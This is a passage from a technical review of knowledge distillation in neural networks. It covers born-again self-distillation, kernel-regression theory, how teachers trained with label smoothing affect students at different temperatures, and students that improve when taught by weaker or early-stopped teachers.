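The other control kept the probability of the teacher's top-ranked class and randomly shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. If the teacher gives a picture of a maple 0.80 for maple, 0.12 for oak and 0.05 for willow, the student might see 0.80 for maple, 0.12 for lorry and 0.05 for crab. The top probability and the unevenness of the others stay the same, but the student can no longer learn from them which classes look alike.

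| Parameters | Teacher | Intact outputs | Intact outputs and hard labels | Weighted hard labels | Shuffled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 | 17.12 | 16.34 |
| Average | 17.49 | 16.50 | 16.88 | 17.39 | 17.11 |

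Weighting helped two of the networks, made no difference to the third and harmed the largest. Furlanello and colleagues counted the tie as an improvement. The average gain of 0.1 points is well within the variation between seeds, so weighting the images probably explains little of the benefit of self-distillation. This result is not evidence against the confidence explanation, because every target in this control was still a hard label. The control may not have changed the training much. The teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images, and if their confidence there was also close to 1, all the weights were nearly equal. The column would then show roughly the effect of training the same network on hard labels a second time.

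After shuffling, 0.38 points of the average 0.99-point gain remained, and all four networks kept some of their gain. Class similarity cannot explain what remained, but it probably explains some of the full gain, since students with intact outputs beat those with shuffled ones in all four networks, and the second set of students did so too.

The 0.38 and 0.61 points don't cleanly separate the effect of restrained confidence from that of class similarity, because shuffling does more than remove information. A target that gives 0.12 to lorry teaches the student something false about maples, and this harm may hide part of the benefit of lower target confidence. Spreading the remaining 0.20 evenly would have been a more neutral control. Random probabilities on random classes also add noise to the labels, which can itself act as a regulariser. The shuffled targets also retain information about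 which images the teacher found difficult, so they resemble label smoothing fitted to each image, an interpretation of self-distillation that researchers developed in 2020.

Adding the hard labels to the intact outputs made all four students worse. Either explanation would lead us to expect this, since a hard label pulls confidence back towards 1 and also dilutes the teacher's pattern. But the two language models that Furlanello and colleagues tested improved only when they trained on both the labels and the outputs.

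### Repeated fitting in kernel regression

In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) gave the first mathematical account of why a model might improve when trained on its own predictions. They studied kernel regression, which predicts a number for a new input from the labels of the training points, giving more influence to points that a similarity function, the kernel, rates as close. Their method picks the function with the smallest penalty, usually the smoothest, among those whose mean squared error on the training points stays within a tolerance ε. That function's values at the training points then become the labels for the next fit, which uses the same tolerance.

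The effect is easiest to see if one splits the labels into patterns. With K training points, the kernel determines K patterns, and any set of labels is a weighted sum of them. Each pattern has a positive number d_k, which is typically large for smooth patterns and small for jagged ones. One fit multiplies the weight of pattern k by

d_k / (c + d_k)

where c > 0 is the strength of the regularisation. The factor is always below 1, and it is smaller for jagged patterns. Every round of self-distillation multiplies by such a factor again, so the jagged patterns fade first. After enough rounds only a few patterns have any noticeable weight, and the student can use only a small part of the functions that were open to its teacher.

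Take two patterns, a smooth one with d = 1 and a jagged one with d = 0.1, and hold c at 0.1. The factors are then 0.91 and 0.50. Suppose the truth consists of the smooth pattern with weight 1, and the labels also contain the jagged pattern with weight 0.5, which is pure noise. The last column adds up the squared errors in the two weights:

| Fit | Share of smooth pattern left | Share of jagged pattern left | Squared error |
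|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, before any fit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| First student | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| Second student | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.066 |
| Third student | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.101 |

The first student is the best because it has lost half of the teacher's remaining noise and only a little of the signal. By the third student hardly any noise is left, and each further round mostly removes signal. The decline is faster in Mobahi and colleagues' setting. The targets shrink each round while the tolerance stays the same, so c has to grow, and eventually the function that is zero everywhere meets the tolerance. They proved a lower bound on the number of rounds before this collapse. In their example with 11 noisy points from a sine curve, the fit first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after the third student.

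A single fit with a stronger penalty does not quite match repeated fits. In the example above, the best single fit has c at about 0.18 and an error of 0.055, compared with 0.046 for the first student. A single fit can shrink the jagged pattern at most ten times as much as the smooth one, because ten is the ratio of their d values, but repeated fits have no such limit. For the same reason, Mobahi and colleagues distinguished self-distillation from early stopping, which they treated as a larger tolerance.

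They then ran up to about ten rounds on real networks, mainly a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy rose at first and later declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell, as the theory predicts. This happened with squared error and with cross-entropy, which the theory does not cover. Networks that stopped training at the same loss did not match the test accuracies of the self-distilled ones.

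The theory does not closely match an image classifier. It applies to squared error, and kernel regression describes a neural network only if the network is extremely wide and its features hardly change in training. The theory also fits a separate function to each class, so it shows one way self-distillation can regularise without any knowledge of class similarity.

One side experiment by Mobahi and colleagues fits neither explanation of distillation well. They replaced the teacher's soft outputs with hard labels for the class it ranked first. These targets carry no information about class similarity, put no limit on confidence, and differ from the original labels on only a small fraction of the images. The students still improved. Mobahi and colleagues found this surprising and suggested a connection with learning from noisy labels.

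### Inheriting the teacher's regularisation

A student may also benefit from regularisation that only its teacher received. Saglietti and Zdeborová (2020), in *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation*, calculated this effect for a simple, solvable case. The data form two overlapping clouds, containing 20% and 80% of the points, and the task is to tell which cloud a point came from. Teacher and student are both linear classifiers, but the student can use only half of the input dimensions. This makes it weaker than its teacher, so the setup is not strictly self-distillation.

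The teacher was trained with an L2 penalty, which works like weight decay. The student had almost no penalty and learned only from the teacher's outputs. It still overfitted less than a student trained on hard labels, because the teacher's moderate outputs kept the student's weights from growing. With enough data, the teacher penalty that produced the best teacher also produced the best student. Whoever trains the student does not need to know how the teacher was regularised.

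This works only if the teacher's outputs are soft. When a linear classifier can separate the training points perfectly and its weights are not penalised, the weights grow without limit and the outputs approach 0 and 1. The student then learns from what are effectively hard labels. An overconfident image classifier used as the teacher causes the same problem.

Saglietti and Zdeborová also asked whether the student could have done as well without a teacher. With 4.5 training points per input dimension, an L2 penalty applied directly to the student gave almost the same test error as distillation, and with 1.5 points per dimension the direct penalty was better. Combining the two never beat a well-chosen direct penalty. In this model, distillation from an ordinary regularised teacher is therefore a substitute for tuning the student. Distillation gave an additional benefit when the teacher made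 the best possible predictions for this kind of data. Its student came close to the lowest error that half of the dimensions allow, which no L2 penalty could achieve.

With two classes there is no class similarity, so everything the student inherits comes from target confidence. The model therefore demonstrates the confidence explanation cleanly, but only in a linear setting. The calculation relies on the replica method from statistical physics, which is not a rigorous proof, though simulations with 4,000 input dimensions agreed with it.

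### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Later theory has mostly confirmed that a few rounds can help and many rounds hurt. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) showed that in linear regression, error first falls and then rises with repeated self-training, because the process removes noise but also loses some signal. In *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) studied linear models in which the penalty and mixing weight can be chosen separately for each round. If the inputs vary unusually strongly in s separate directions, s rounds give the lowest prediction error within a broad class of methods, and fewer rounds are strictly worse. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, self-distillation has no advantage over ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty).

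Whether self-distillation can beat a well-tuned teacher therefore depends on the data. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, proved that a student with the right mixture of labels and teacher predictions beats its teacher whenever a small change in the teacher's penalty would have changed the teacher's error. The best weight on the teacher's predictions is positive if the penalty is too weak and negative if it is too strong; a negative weight moves the student away from its teacher. The gain disappears at the teacher's best penalty, although a student of a differently tuned teacher may still do better than any teacher. A student beat every teacher on two of their four main datasets, but not on CIFAR-10, where they fitted ridge regression to the features of a pretrained ResNet.

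This suggests that the 2018 students might have gained less from a teacher with better-tuned regularisation. Furlanello and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work on Wide-ResNets, and apart from distillation, their DenseNets used only weight decay as a regulariser. The ridge result doesn't show whether better tuning would have reduced the gains, because its features are fixed, while every born-again network learned its features from scratch.

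*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) attributes the gain to the correction of wrong labels. It studied a linear classifier on two clouds of points, with and without mislabelled points. Without them, one round of self-distillation lowered the error by less than 0.4%, even with the best settings. With them, the gains were larger, and hard labels from the teacher worked about as well as soft ones in most cases. This could explain why students improved on hard labels in Mobahi and colleagues' side experiment. It is also evidence against a large role for soft confidence, at least in a linear model, because with two classes a soft label adds only the teacher's confidence to the hard label.

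*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) describes how such a correction can work. A self-distilled student in effect averages the labels of similar examples. If most of a mislabelled example's neighbours have the right label, the average favours that label. The same averaging lowers the student's confidence on correctly labelled examples, because some of their neighbours are mislabelled. Lower confidence is then a side effect of the correction, not the cause of the higher accuracy. When close to half of the labels are wrong, the average becomes unreliable and the correction fails.

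In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) dispute that distillation leads to a better solution. In their models, a student trained on the teacher's predictions reaches the same solution as one trained on the labels, but faster, because the predictions lack the random variation of individual labels. The speedup grows with that variation and vanishes when the input almost determines the label.

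Their result and that of Mobahi and colleagues are compatible, because the models of Xie, Schmidt and Duchi contain no penalty. Without one, c is 0 and the factor d_k / (c + d_k) is 1, so a second fit changes nothing. In these models self-distillation strengthens existing regularisation but cannot create any. It is harder to say which case applies to deep networks, since weight decay, a limited number of training steps and the architecture all regularise them to some degree. Faster training could also explain part of the gain in a born-again network, which gets the same number of steps as its teacher. But the image determines nearly all CIFAR labels, so on this account the effect should be small.

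## Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019: teachers trained with label smoothing

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained teachers with label smoothing, which mixes each hard label with a uniform distribution over all classes. Smoothing improved the networks' calibration and made the teachers more accurate, but their students did worse than the students of teachers trained on hard labels. This result is evidence against the view that distillation works mainly by limiting the student's confidence. On that view, a well-calibrated teacher should teach better than an overconfident one, which restrains its student very little.

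A teacher trained with label smoothing (a smoothed teacher) gives its student moderately confident targets, but it has learned from targets that treat all incorrect classes alike. Its failure as a teacher therefore supports the class-similarity explanation of distillation. However, later experiments found smoothed teachers that taught better than hard-label ones, mostly at low temperatures.

### Calibration without a teacher

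Müller and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins for networks trained on hard labels, for the same networks after temperature scaling, and for networks trained with label smoothing:

| Network | Dataset | Hard labels | Hard labels, then one temperature | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 56 layers | CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (λ = 0.05) |
| Inception-v4 | ImageNet | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (λ = 0.1) |

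Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error in both cases. It removed about as much as temperature scaling did on CIFAR-100 and somewhat less on ImageNet, where the researchers had not tuned λ much. With λ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

A third network, which translated English into German, shows that good calibration does not guarantee informative probabilities. Label smoothing cut its ECE from 5.6% to 1.9% and improved its translations, but training on hard labels gave a lower cross-entropy at every temperature that Müller and colleagues tried.

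### Better teachers with worse students

The researchers first noticed the problem when they repeated the MNIST experiment from the 2015 distillation paper, with networks of the same sizes and shifted digits for the teacher only. These are the errors on the test images:

| Teacher's training | Teacher's errors | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels and dropout | 67 | 74 |
| Label smoothing, no dropout | 59 | 91 |

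The second teacher, trained with label smoothing, made eight fewer errors than the first, but its student made 17 more than the first teacher's student. The comparison does not isolate label smoothing, because the second teacher also trained without dropout. The second student probably still learned a good deal from its teacher, perhaps about shifted digits, since it made 91 errors, while a network of its size trained without a teacher in 2015 made 146.

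The experiment on CIFAR-10 is more informative. The teacher was a 56-layer ResNet and the student an AlexNet, an older and less accurate convolutional network. Müller and colleagues trained the student in three ways, with the same procedure and five random seeds for each setting, and changed only the targets:

- smoothed labels and no teacher, with λ from 0 to 0.75
- the outputs of a hard-label teacher, softened with seven temperatures from 1 to 16
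- the outputs of smoothed teachers, with λ up to 0.75 and the temperature always at 1

To compare these targets on one scale, they measured how much probability each kind gives to the incorrect classes:

γ = C / (C − 1) × average probability on all incorrect classes together

C is the number of classes, and the average runs over the training images. The factor C / (C − 1) makes γ equal to λ for an ordinary smoothed label. For example, with ten classes and λ = 0.15, the nine incorrect classes together get 0.135, and 0.135 × 10/9 = 0.15. Two sets of targets with the same γ have the same average target confidence, so average target confidence cannot explain any difference between their students.

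Label smoothing without a teacher slightly lowered the student's accuracy. At all seven temperatures, students of the hard-label teacher were more accurate than students trained on smoothed labels. Students of teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than those trained on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse, although smoothing had raised the teacher's accuracy for all values of λ up to 0.6.

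Lowering target confidence alone did not improve this student's accuracy, which is strong evidence against the simplest form of the confidence explanation. The hard-label teacher may instead have helped because its outputs contained class similarity, or because their confidence varied from image to image, whereas smoothed labels have the same confidence for every image. Müller and colleagues attributed the benefit to class similarity.

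Müller, Kornblith and Hinton did not measure the calibration of the distilled students. Their setup would have complicated that measurement, because they softened only the teacher's logits and left the student's temperature at 1. A student that matches these targets copies the softened confidence rather than the teacher's original confidence. This difference does not affect the predicted class, so the accuracy comparison is still valid.

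### A logit as a distance to a template

To explain why smoothing harms a teacher, Müller and colleagues looked at the last layer of the network. Let x be the vector of numbers that enters this layer for one image, and w_k the layer's weights for class k. The logit of class k is the product x·w_k. One can think of w_k as a template for the class, because the squared distance between x and w_k is

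|x − w_k|² = |x|² − 2 x·w_k + |w_k|²

The first term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the softmax, and the last term is usually about the same for every class. The middle term is the logit with a negative sign, so a class has a high logit when the image lies close to its template. The difference between two logits is half the difference between the two squared distances.

With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the output equals the target. All the incorrect classes then have the same probability and therefore the same logit, and the correct class's logit is higher by

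log(C (1 − λ) / λ + 1)

With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the target gap between the correct logit and each of the others is log 91, or about 4.5. Training therefore moves each image's representation close to its own class's template and equally far from all the others. A photograph of a maple should end up no closer to the oak template than to the lorry template.

Hard labels keep pushing the correct logit up relative to the rest, but once the incorrect classes all have tiny probabilities, the loss does almost nothing to make their logits equal. Some maple images can stay closer to oak and others closer to willow, and a student can learn from these differences.

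### Two poodles and a tench

Müller and colleagues visualised this by choosing three classes at a time, finding the plane through their templates, and projecting images of those classes onto it. With hard labels, the training images formed broad clusters. With smoothed labels, they formed tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. This happened with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet, whether or not smoothing changed the network's accuracy.

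The most instructive picture shows toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. After training on hard labels, the two poodle clusters lay next to each other and spread continuously towards the tench, so an image's position showed how much that poodle resembled a tench. After training with label smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc centred on the tench template, which means they were all about equally far from it. Almost all the information about how much each poodle resembled a tench had disappeared.

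The pictures also show how a network can group its training images into tight clusters and still be well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the validation images of a class spread out of the cluster towards the centre of the triangle, where confidence is lower. Calibration is measured on these new images, but a student usually learns from the teacher's outputs on the training images, where smoothing has removed most of the variation.

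Kornblith and other colleagues had already found that ImageNet networks trained with label smoothing were less accurate when transferred to other tasks, which, like distillation, depend on information beyond the correct class.

### How much information is left

Müller and colleagues then estimated the loss with a number, the mutual information between an image and the teacher's logits. They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the CIFAR-10 training images. X is the identity of the image, and Y is the difference between its airplane and dog logits. Random crops and flips make Y vary somewhat even for a single image. The mutual information is

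I(X; Y) = average of log [p(y | x) / p(y)]

where p(y | x) is the probability density of a value y for one particular image, and p(y) is the density over all 600. Two extreme cases show what the number means. If every image had its own distinct range of values, p(y | x) would be 600 times p(y), and the mutual information would be log 600, or about 6.4. If all airplanes shared one range and all dogs another, the ratio would be 2 and the mutual information log 2, or about 0.69. The logits would then reveal whether the image shows an airplane or a dog and nothing more, which the student could have learned from the hard label.

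During training the estimate rose quickly and then fell slowly, especially with label smoothing, and late in training it stayed only slightly above log 2. This agrees with the pictures, but the estimate is rough. It covers one pair of classes, assumes that Y is normally distributed for each image, and uses five altered copies of each image. It also cannot separate class similarity from confidence. An airplane may have an unusually small logit difference because it looks like a dog or because the network is generally unsure about it.

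### Skewed confidence as a second cause

Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, using CIFAR-100 with a 56-layer ResNet as the teacher and a 20-layer ResNet as the student. Training the teacher with label smoothing (λ = 0.1) raised its accuracy from 75.39% to 76.69% but lowered the student's from 76.00% to 75.02%.

Label smoothing made the teacher less useful here, but its student still did better than the same network trained without a teacher, which reached 72.51% with hard labels and 73.87% with label smoothing. The smoothed teacher added more than a percentage point over smoothing alone, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiment it had added nothing.

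Tang and colleagues confirmed that label smoothing removes information about class similarity. At a temperature of 10, the hard-label teacher's probabilities for classes from the same super-class, such as maple and oak, rose and fell together across images, but this pattern disappeared when the teacher was trained with label smoothing.

Tang and colleagues proposed a second cause, the teacher's confidence in the correct class. A hard-label teacher's confidence differs between easy and difficult images. They argued that these differences help the student by changing how strongly each image affects its training. Training on smoothed labels skewed the distribution of the teacher's confidence, which made confidence a poorer guide to an image's difficulty.

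To test this, they also trained students on targets that kept only the teacher's confidence in the correct class and divided the rest equally. With these targets, smoothing the teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 74.81% to 74.13%. With targets that kept only class similarity, accuracy fell from 74.40% to 74.01%. In their main experiments, the accuracy of such students had a standard deviation of almost 0.2 points between runs, so the figures do not show which kind of loss matters more. But they suggest that the damage is not limited to class similarity, and they support a different form of the confidence explanation, in which the teacher helps by giving each image a suitable target confidence and not simply by lowering confidence everywhere.

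### Shen and colleagues: smoothing separates similar classes

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the general conclusion. They drew the same kind of picture for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and agreed that smoothing erases information about how much a poodle resembles a tench. But they argued that a student hardly needs this information because poodles and tench are easy to tell apart. Toy and miniature poodles are hard to distinguish, and smoothing moved the centres of their clusters further apart. In their view, this separation helps the student more than the lost information harms it.

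Their distillation experiments used T = 1 and no hard labels, with a 50-layer ResNet as the teacher. Besides ImageNet they used CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, many of which look alike. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Network | Hard-label teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Teacher | 76.06 | 76.13 |
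| ImageNet | Student, 18 layers | 71.43 | 71.82 |
| ImageNet | Student, 50 layers | 76.33 | 77.05 |
| CUB-200-2011 | Teacher | 79.93 | 81.50 |
| CUB-200-2011 | Student, 18 layers | 77.12 | 78.38 |
| CUB-200-2011 | Student, 50 layers | 80.91 | 82.36 |

The smoothed teacher produced the better student in all four comparisons. Shen and colleagues concluded that a teacher's accuracy matters more than whether it was trained with smoothing. Their results on iNaturalist 2019, a collection of species photographs with very uneven class sizes, fit this view. Smoothing lowered the teacher's accuracy there from 73.7% to 72.9%, and the 50-layer student's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 72.8%.

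Teacher accuracy could also account for the gains on the bird images, where the teacher improved by 1.6 points and the students by 1.3 and 1.4. On ImageNet, the teacher improved by only 0.07 points, but the 50-layer student improved by 0.73. A simpler explanation for the student's gain is that it received label smoothing through its teacher. At T = 1, a hard-label teacher's outputs on its own training images tend to be close to hard labels, while a smoothed teacher's are soft. Shen and colleagues observed that the smoothed teacher's students had a much higher training loss but equal or better accuracy on new images, and described this as protection from overfitting.

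Another result in their paper supports this reading. Trained without a teacher for 160 epochs, the 50-layer ResNet reached 76.53% with hard labels and 77.11% with label smoothing. The distilled students, which trained for 200 epochs, reached 76.33% and 77.05%. For this architecture, neither teacher appears to have added anything beyond what longer training and ordinary smoothing could provide. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a smoothed teacher passes on class similarity, because the hard-label teacher wasn't passing on much useful information either.

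Mason-Williams and colleagues also obtained high accuracy without a teacher's information about class similarity. They found that networks trained with label smoothing resembled the teacher no more closely than normally trained networks did, whereas distilled students tended to copy the teacher's mistakes.

Shen and colleagues also introduced a measure of erased information, based on how much a teacher's outputs vary among images of one class. Smoothing reduced this variation only slightly, from 0.322 to 0.311 for the 50-layer ResNet. But the measure is a weak test of the original claim because it uses only the probability of the correct class, not how the rest is divided among the incorrect classes. The published code also computes it on validation images, while the tight clusters that concerned Müller and colleagues were of training images.

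### Chandrasegaran and colleagues: the role of temperature

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, proposed that the two sides disagreed because they had used different temperatures. They trained many students from the same pair of 50-layer ResNet teachers on each dataset, again without hard labels, and varied T. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 are compact networks for devices with little computing power. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

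| Dataset | Student | T = 1, hard-label teacher | T = 1, smoothed teacher | T = 3, hard-label teacher | T = 3, smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet, 18 layers | 71.55 | 71.62 | 69.57 | 66.57 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 50 layers | 76.50 | 77.04 | 75.39 | 75.82 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 68.85 | 69.91 | 68.55 | 58.18 |
| CUB-200-2011 | ResNet, 18 layers | 80.17 | 80.95 | 80.79 | 78.20 |
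| CUB-200-2011 | ResNet, 50 layers | 82.90 | 83.74 | 82.09 | 82.14 |
| CUB-200-2011 | MobileNetV2 | 81.14 | 81.73 | 81.26 | 78.96 |

At T = 1, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in all six cases. At T = 3, its student was behind in four cases, by between 2 and 10 points; the exceptions were the 50-layer students. (For the 18-layer student of the smoothed ImageNet teacher at T = 3, the paper's supplement gives 67.70% instead of 66.57%, but the student is behind with either figure.) On ImageNet, the smoothed teacher's 50-layer student was still ahead at T = 3 and even at T = 64, so temperature alone does not determine which teacher produces the better student. A student as large as its teacher seems to be harmed less by the teacher's label smoothing than a small student is.

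Chandrasegaran and colleagues attributed the harm to "systematic diffusion". Smoothing leaves some class similarity intact. Given photographs of standard poodles, their smoothed teacher assigned miniature poodle, on average, at least 100 times the probability it assigned to any of 976 other classes. Raising the temperature T increases the miniature poodle's share, and the student learns to place the two breeds closer together, which undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues had credited with the benefit. In training images of five kinds of retriever and five kinds of snake, each class likewise moved towards its closest relatives as T rose from 1 to 3, and relatively further from unrelated classes.

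Part of the harm has a simpler cause. A smoothed teacher's targets flatten very quickly as the temperature rises. Suppose an ImageNet teacher has fitted its smoothed labels exactly, with λ = 0.1. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.9001 and each of the other 999 classes 0.0001, a logit difference of about 9.1. At T = 3 the difference shrinks to about 3.0, so the correct class is only 21 times as probable as each of the 999 others, and the target confidence falls to 2%. With ten classes and the same λ and T, it would be 33%.

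Chandrasegaran and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing teachers whose targets had equal entropy. On the bird images, the smoothed teacher at T = 3 had the same average entropy as the hard-label teacher at T = 5.638. The 18-layer student reached 78.20% with the smoothed teacher and 78.72% with the hard-label one. Since a difference remained, they concluded that the flatness of the targets cannot explain the results.

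It cannot explain all of them, but their figures suggest that it explains most of the loss at T = 3. The difference was 2.6 points with both teachers at that temperature and 0.5 with equal entropy, so about four fifths of it disappeared. For MobileNetV2 the difference shrank by a similar proportion, from 2.3 points to 0.4. The rest could come from erased class similarity, diffusion or both.

The clearest sign that label smoothing erased information appears at T = 64, where both teachers' targets are almost uniform and distillation comes close to matching logits. The 18-layer student on bird images reached 73.6% with the hard-label teacher and 67.2% with the smoothed one. Because the targets differed so little in confidence, the smoothed teacher's logits must themselves have been less useful. T = 64 would still be a poor choice for either teacher, since both produced much better students at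 T = 1.

### Conditions that reconcile the results

Temperature may explain most of the results. At T = 1, a hard-label teacher's targets on the training images are often almost hard, so little class similarity reaches the student. Smoothing the teacher's labels then removes little useful information, and the softer targets act as a regulariser. At higher temperatures, the hard-label teacher's small probabilities start to influence the student, while the smoothed teacher's targets contain fewer useful differences and flatten sooner. This fits the MNIST result, because Müller and colleagues trained that student to match the teacher's logits, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. It also fits the CIFAR-100 result, since Tang and colleagues list T = 5 as their setting for distillation on that dataset.

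The CIFAR-10 experiment is harder to explain this way. The smoothed teachers were always used at T = 1, the setting that Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend for them, yet their students did no better than with label smoothing alone. The hard-label teacher produced better students even at T = 1. One possible reason is that label smoothing did not help the AlexNet student, so softer targets brought no benefit. Smoothing did help the 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

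For someone who can tune the temperature, the choice of teacher matters less than the dispute suggests. At the best temperature for each teacher in Chandrasegaran and colleagues' experiments, the 18-layer student on ImageNet reaches 71.6% accuracy with the smoothed teacher and 71.5% with the hard-label one. MobileNetV2 on bird images reaches 81.7% and 81.9%, respectively. The 50-layer students score half a point to a point higher with the smoothed teacher.

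The advice to keep T at 1 with a smoothed teacher may also depend on how long the student trains. Frank and Davis got good results at high temperatures even though they fine-tuned their standard teachers with label smoothing of 0.1. Their students trained for 512 epochs on CIFAR-100 and 1,024 on a set of pet photographs, compared with 200 in the experiments of Chandrasegaran and colleagues. With stochastic gradient descent, which Chandrasegaran and colleagues also used, low temperatures worked better in short runs and high temperatures in long ones. Some of the harm at T = 3 may therefore reflect students that had not finished learning from very flat targets. Frank and Davis also fine-tuned their pretrained teachers for only 20 or 40 epochs, which may have preserved more of the class similarity from pretraining.

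## Yuan and colleagues, 2020: weak teachers that still help

The experiments with label smoothing suggest that a student benefits from learning which classes its teacher treats as similar, at least at higher temperatures. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2020) found that students improved even when their teachers were much less accurate than they were. A teacher that misclassifies most images should be of little use if class similarity is the main benefit. They concluded that soft targets help at least as much by regularising the student as by showing which classes are similar.

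### Students that taught their teachers

Their first experiment reversed the usual roles. After training a large and a small network on hard labels, they used the small one as the teacher for a new copy of the large one. The teachers were MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, two compact networks with accuracies of 68.38% and 70.34% on CIFAR-100. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

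| Student | Hard labels | MobileNetV2 as teacher | ShuffleNetV2 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | 75.87 | 77.28 | 77.35 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 78.16 | 79.30 | 79.43 |
| DenseNet, 121 layers | 79.04 | 79.55 | 79.83 |

All the students improved by 0.5 to 1.5 points, although their teachers were 6 to 11 points less accurate than the students. Large networks also gained 0.15 to 0.92 points from small ones on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. A larger network can also benefit when it trains together with a smaller one and each learns from the other's outputs. In *Online Knowledge Distillation via Collaborative Learning*, a 50-layer ResNet gained 1.0 point on ImageNet from an 18-layer one.

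These gains don't rule out class similarity as the cause. A network with 68% accuracy on 100 classes must have learned a good deal about which classes look alike, and it may correctly classify some images that the larger network gets wrong. In the earlier born-again experiments, a DenseNet had also improved with a less accurate teacher.

Another result from Yuan and colleagues is better evidence for regularisation. With label smoothing and no teacher, the 18-layer ResNet reached 77.26%, almost the same as with MobileNetV2 as its teacher. For this network, ordinary smoothing could account for the whole gain.

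### A teacher with 15% accuracy

In the second experiment, Yuan and colleagues stopped the teacher's training early. An 18-layer ResNet had an accuracy of 15.48% on CIFAR-100 after one epoch. After 50 of the usual 200 epochs, a 50-layer ResNet had reached 45.82%, and a 29-layer ResNeXt (a ResNet with parallel branches in its layers) had reached 51.94%. Without a teacher, the student MobileNetV2 again reached 68.38% and the student ShuffleNetV2 70.34%.

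| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy when stopped early | MobileNetV2, early teacher | MobileNetV2, finished teacher | ShuffleNetV2, early teacher | ShuffleNetV2, finished teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | 15.48 | 70.65 | 71.05 | 71.82 | 72.05 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 45.82 | 71.45 | 71.04 | 72.11 | 72.15 |
| ResNeXt, 29 layers | 51.94 | 71.52 | 71.65 | 72.26 | – |

The one-epoch teacher raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.27 points, about 85% of the gain from the fully trained version of the same teacher. The result was weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where a one-epoch ResNet with 9.41% accuracy raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 1.16 points, compared with 1.64 from the fully trained ResNet, and ShuffleNetV2's by only 0.15, compared with 0.68.

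The student learned something useful from a teacher that was wrong about 85% of the images, even though Yuan and colleagues gave the teacher term a weight of 0.95 and the hard label only 0.05. At T = 1 these weights would probably have ruined the student's accuracy, because the combined target would have favoured a wrong class whenever the teacher gave that class at least 0.06 more probability than the correct one.

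But they used T = 20, close to the high-temperature limit, where the teacher term pulls the student's logits towards the teacher's. If z_c and v_c are the student's and the teacher's logits for the correct class, p_c the student's confidence in it at T = 1, and N the number of classes, the two terms balance when

z_c − v_c = N × (1 − α) / α × (1 − p_c)

With 100 classes and α = 0.95, the right-hand side is 5.3 × (1 − p_c). While p_c is small, the hard label can therefore lift the correct class's logit about 5 above the teacher's, which multiplies its odds by about 150. A network that has trained for one epoch probably has fairly small differences between its logits, so this is often enough to put the correct class first. (The calculation includes the factor T². The paper's formula omits it, but without it the teacher would have had almost no influence at T = 20.)

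### How much a weak teacher knows

Yuan and colleagues assumed that a teacher with such low accuracy has no reliable information about class similarity. This is doubtful, since 15% is 15 times the accuracy of guessing among 100 classes. A teacher that recognises the right one of the 20 super-classes for three images out of four, and then guesses among its five classes, will be right 15% of the time. It cannot distinguish a maple from an oak, but it gives a maple picture high probabilities for trees and low ones for vehicles, which is the kind of pattern that the class-similarity explanation requires.

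A real network trained for one epoch probably classifies some easy classes well and confuses many others, so the example shows only that a network with low accuracy can still produce informative outputs. A cleaner test would have been to use a teacher with random weights, or to shuffle the weak teacher's probabilities for the incorrect classes as in the born-again experiments.

### The link with label smoothing

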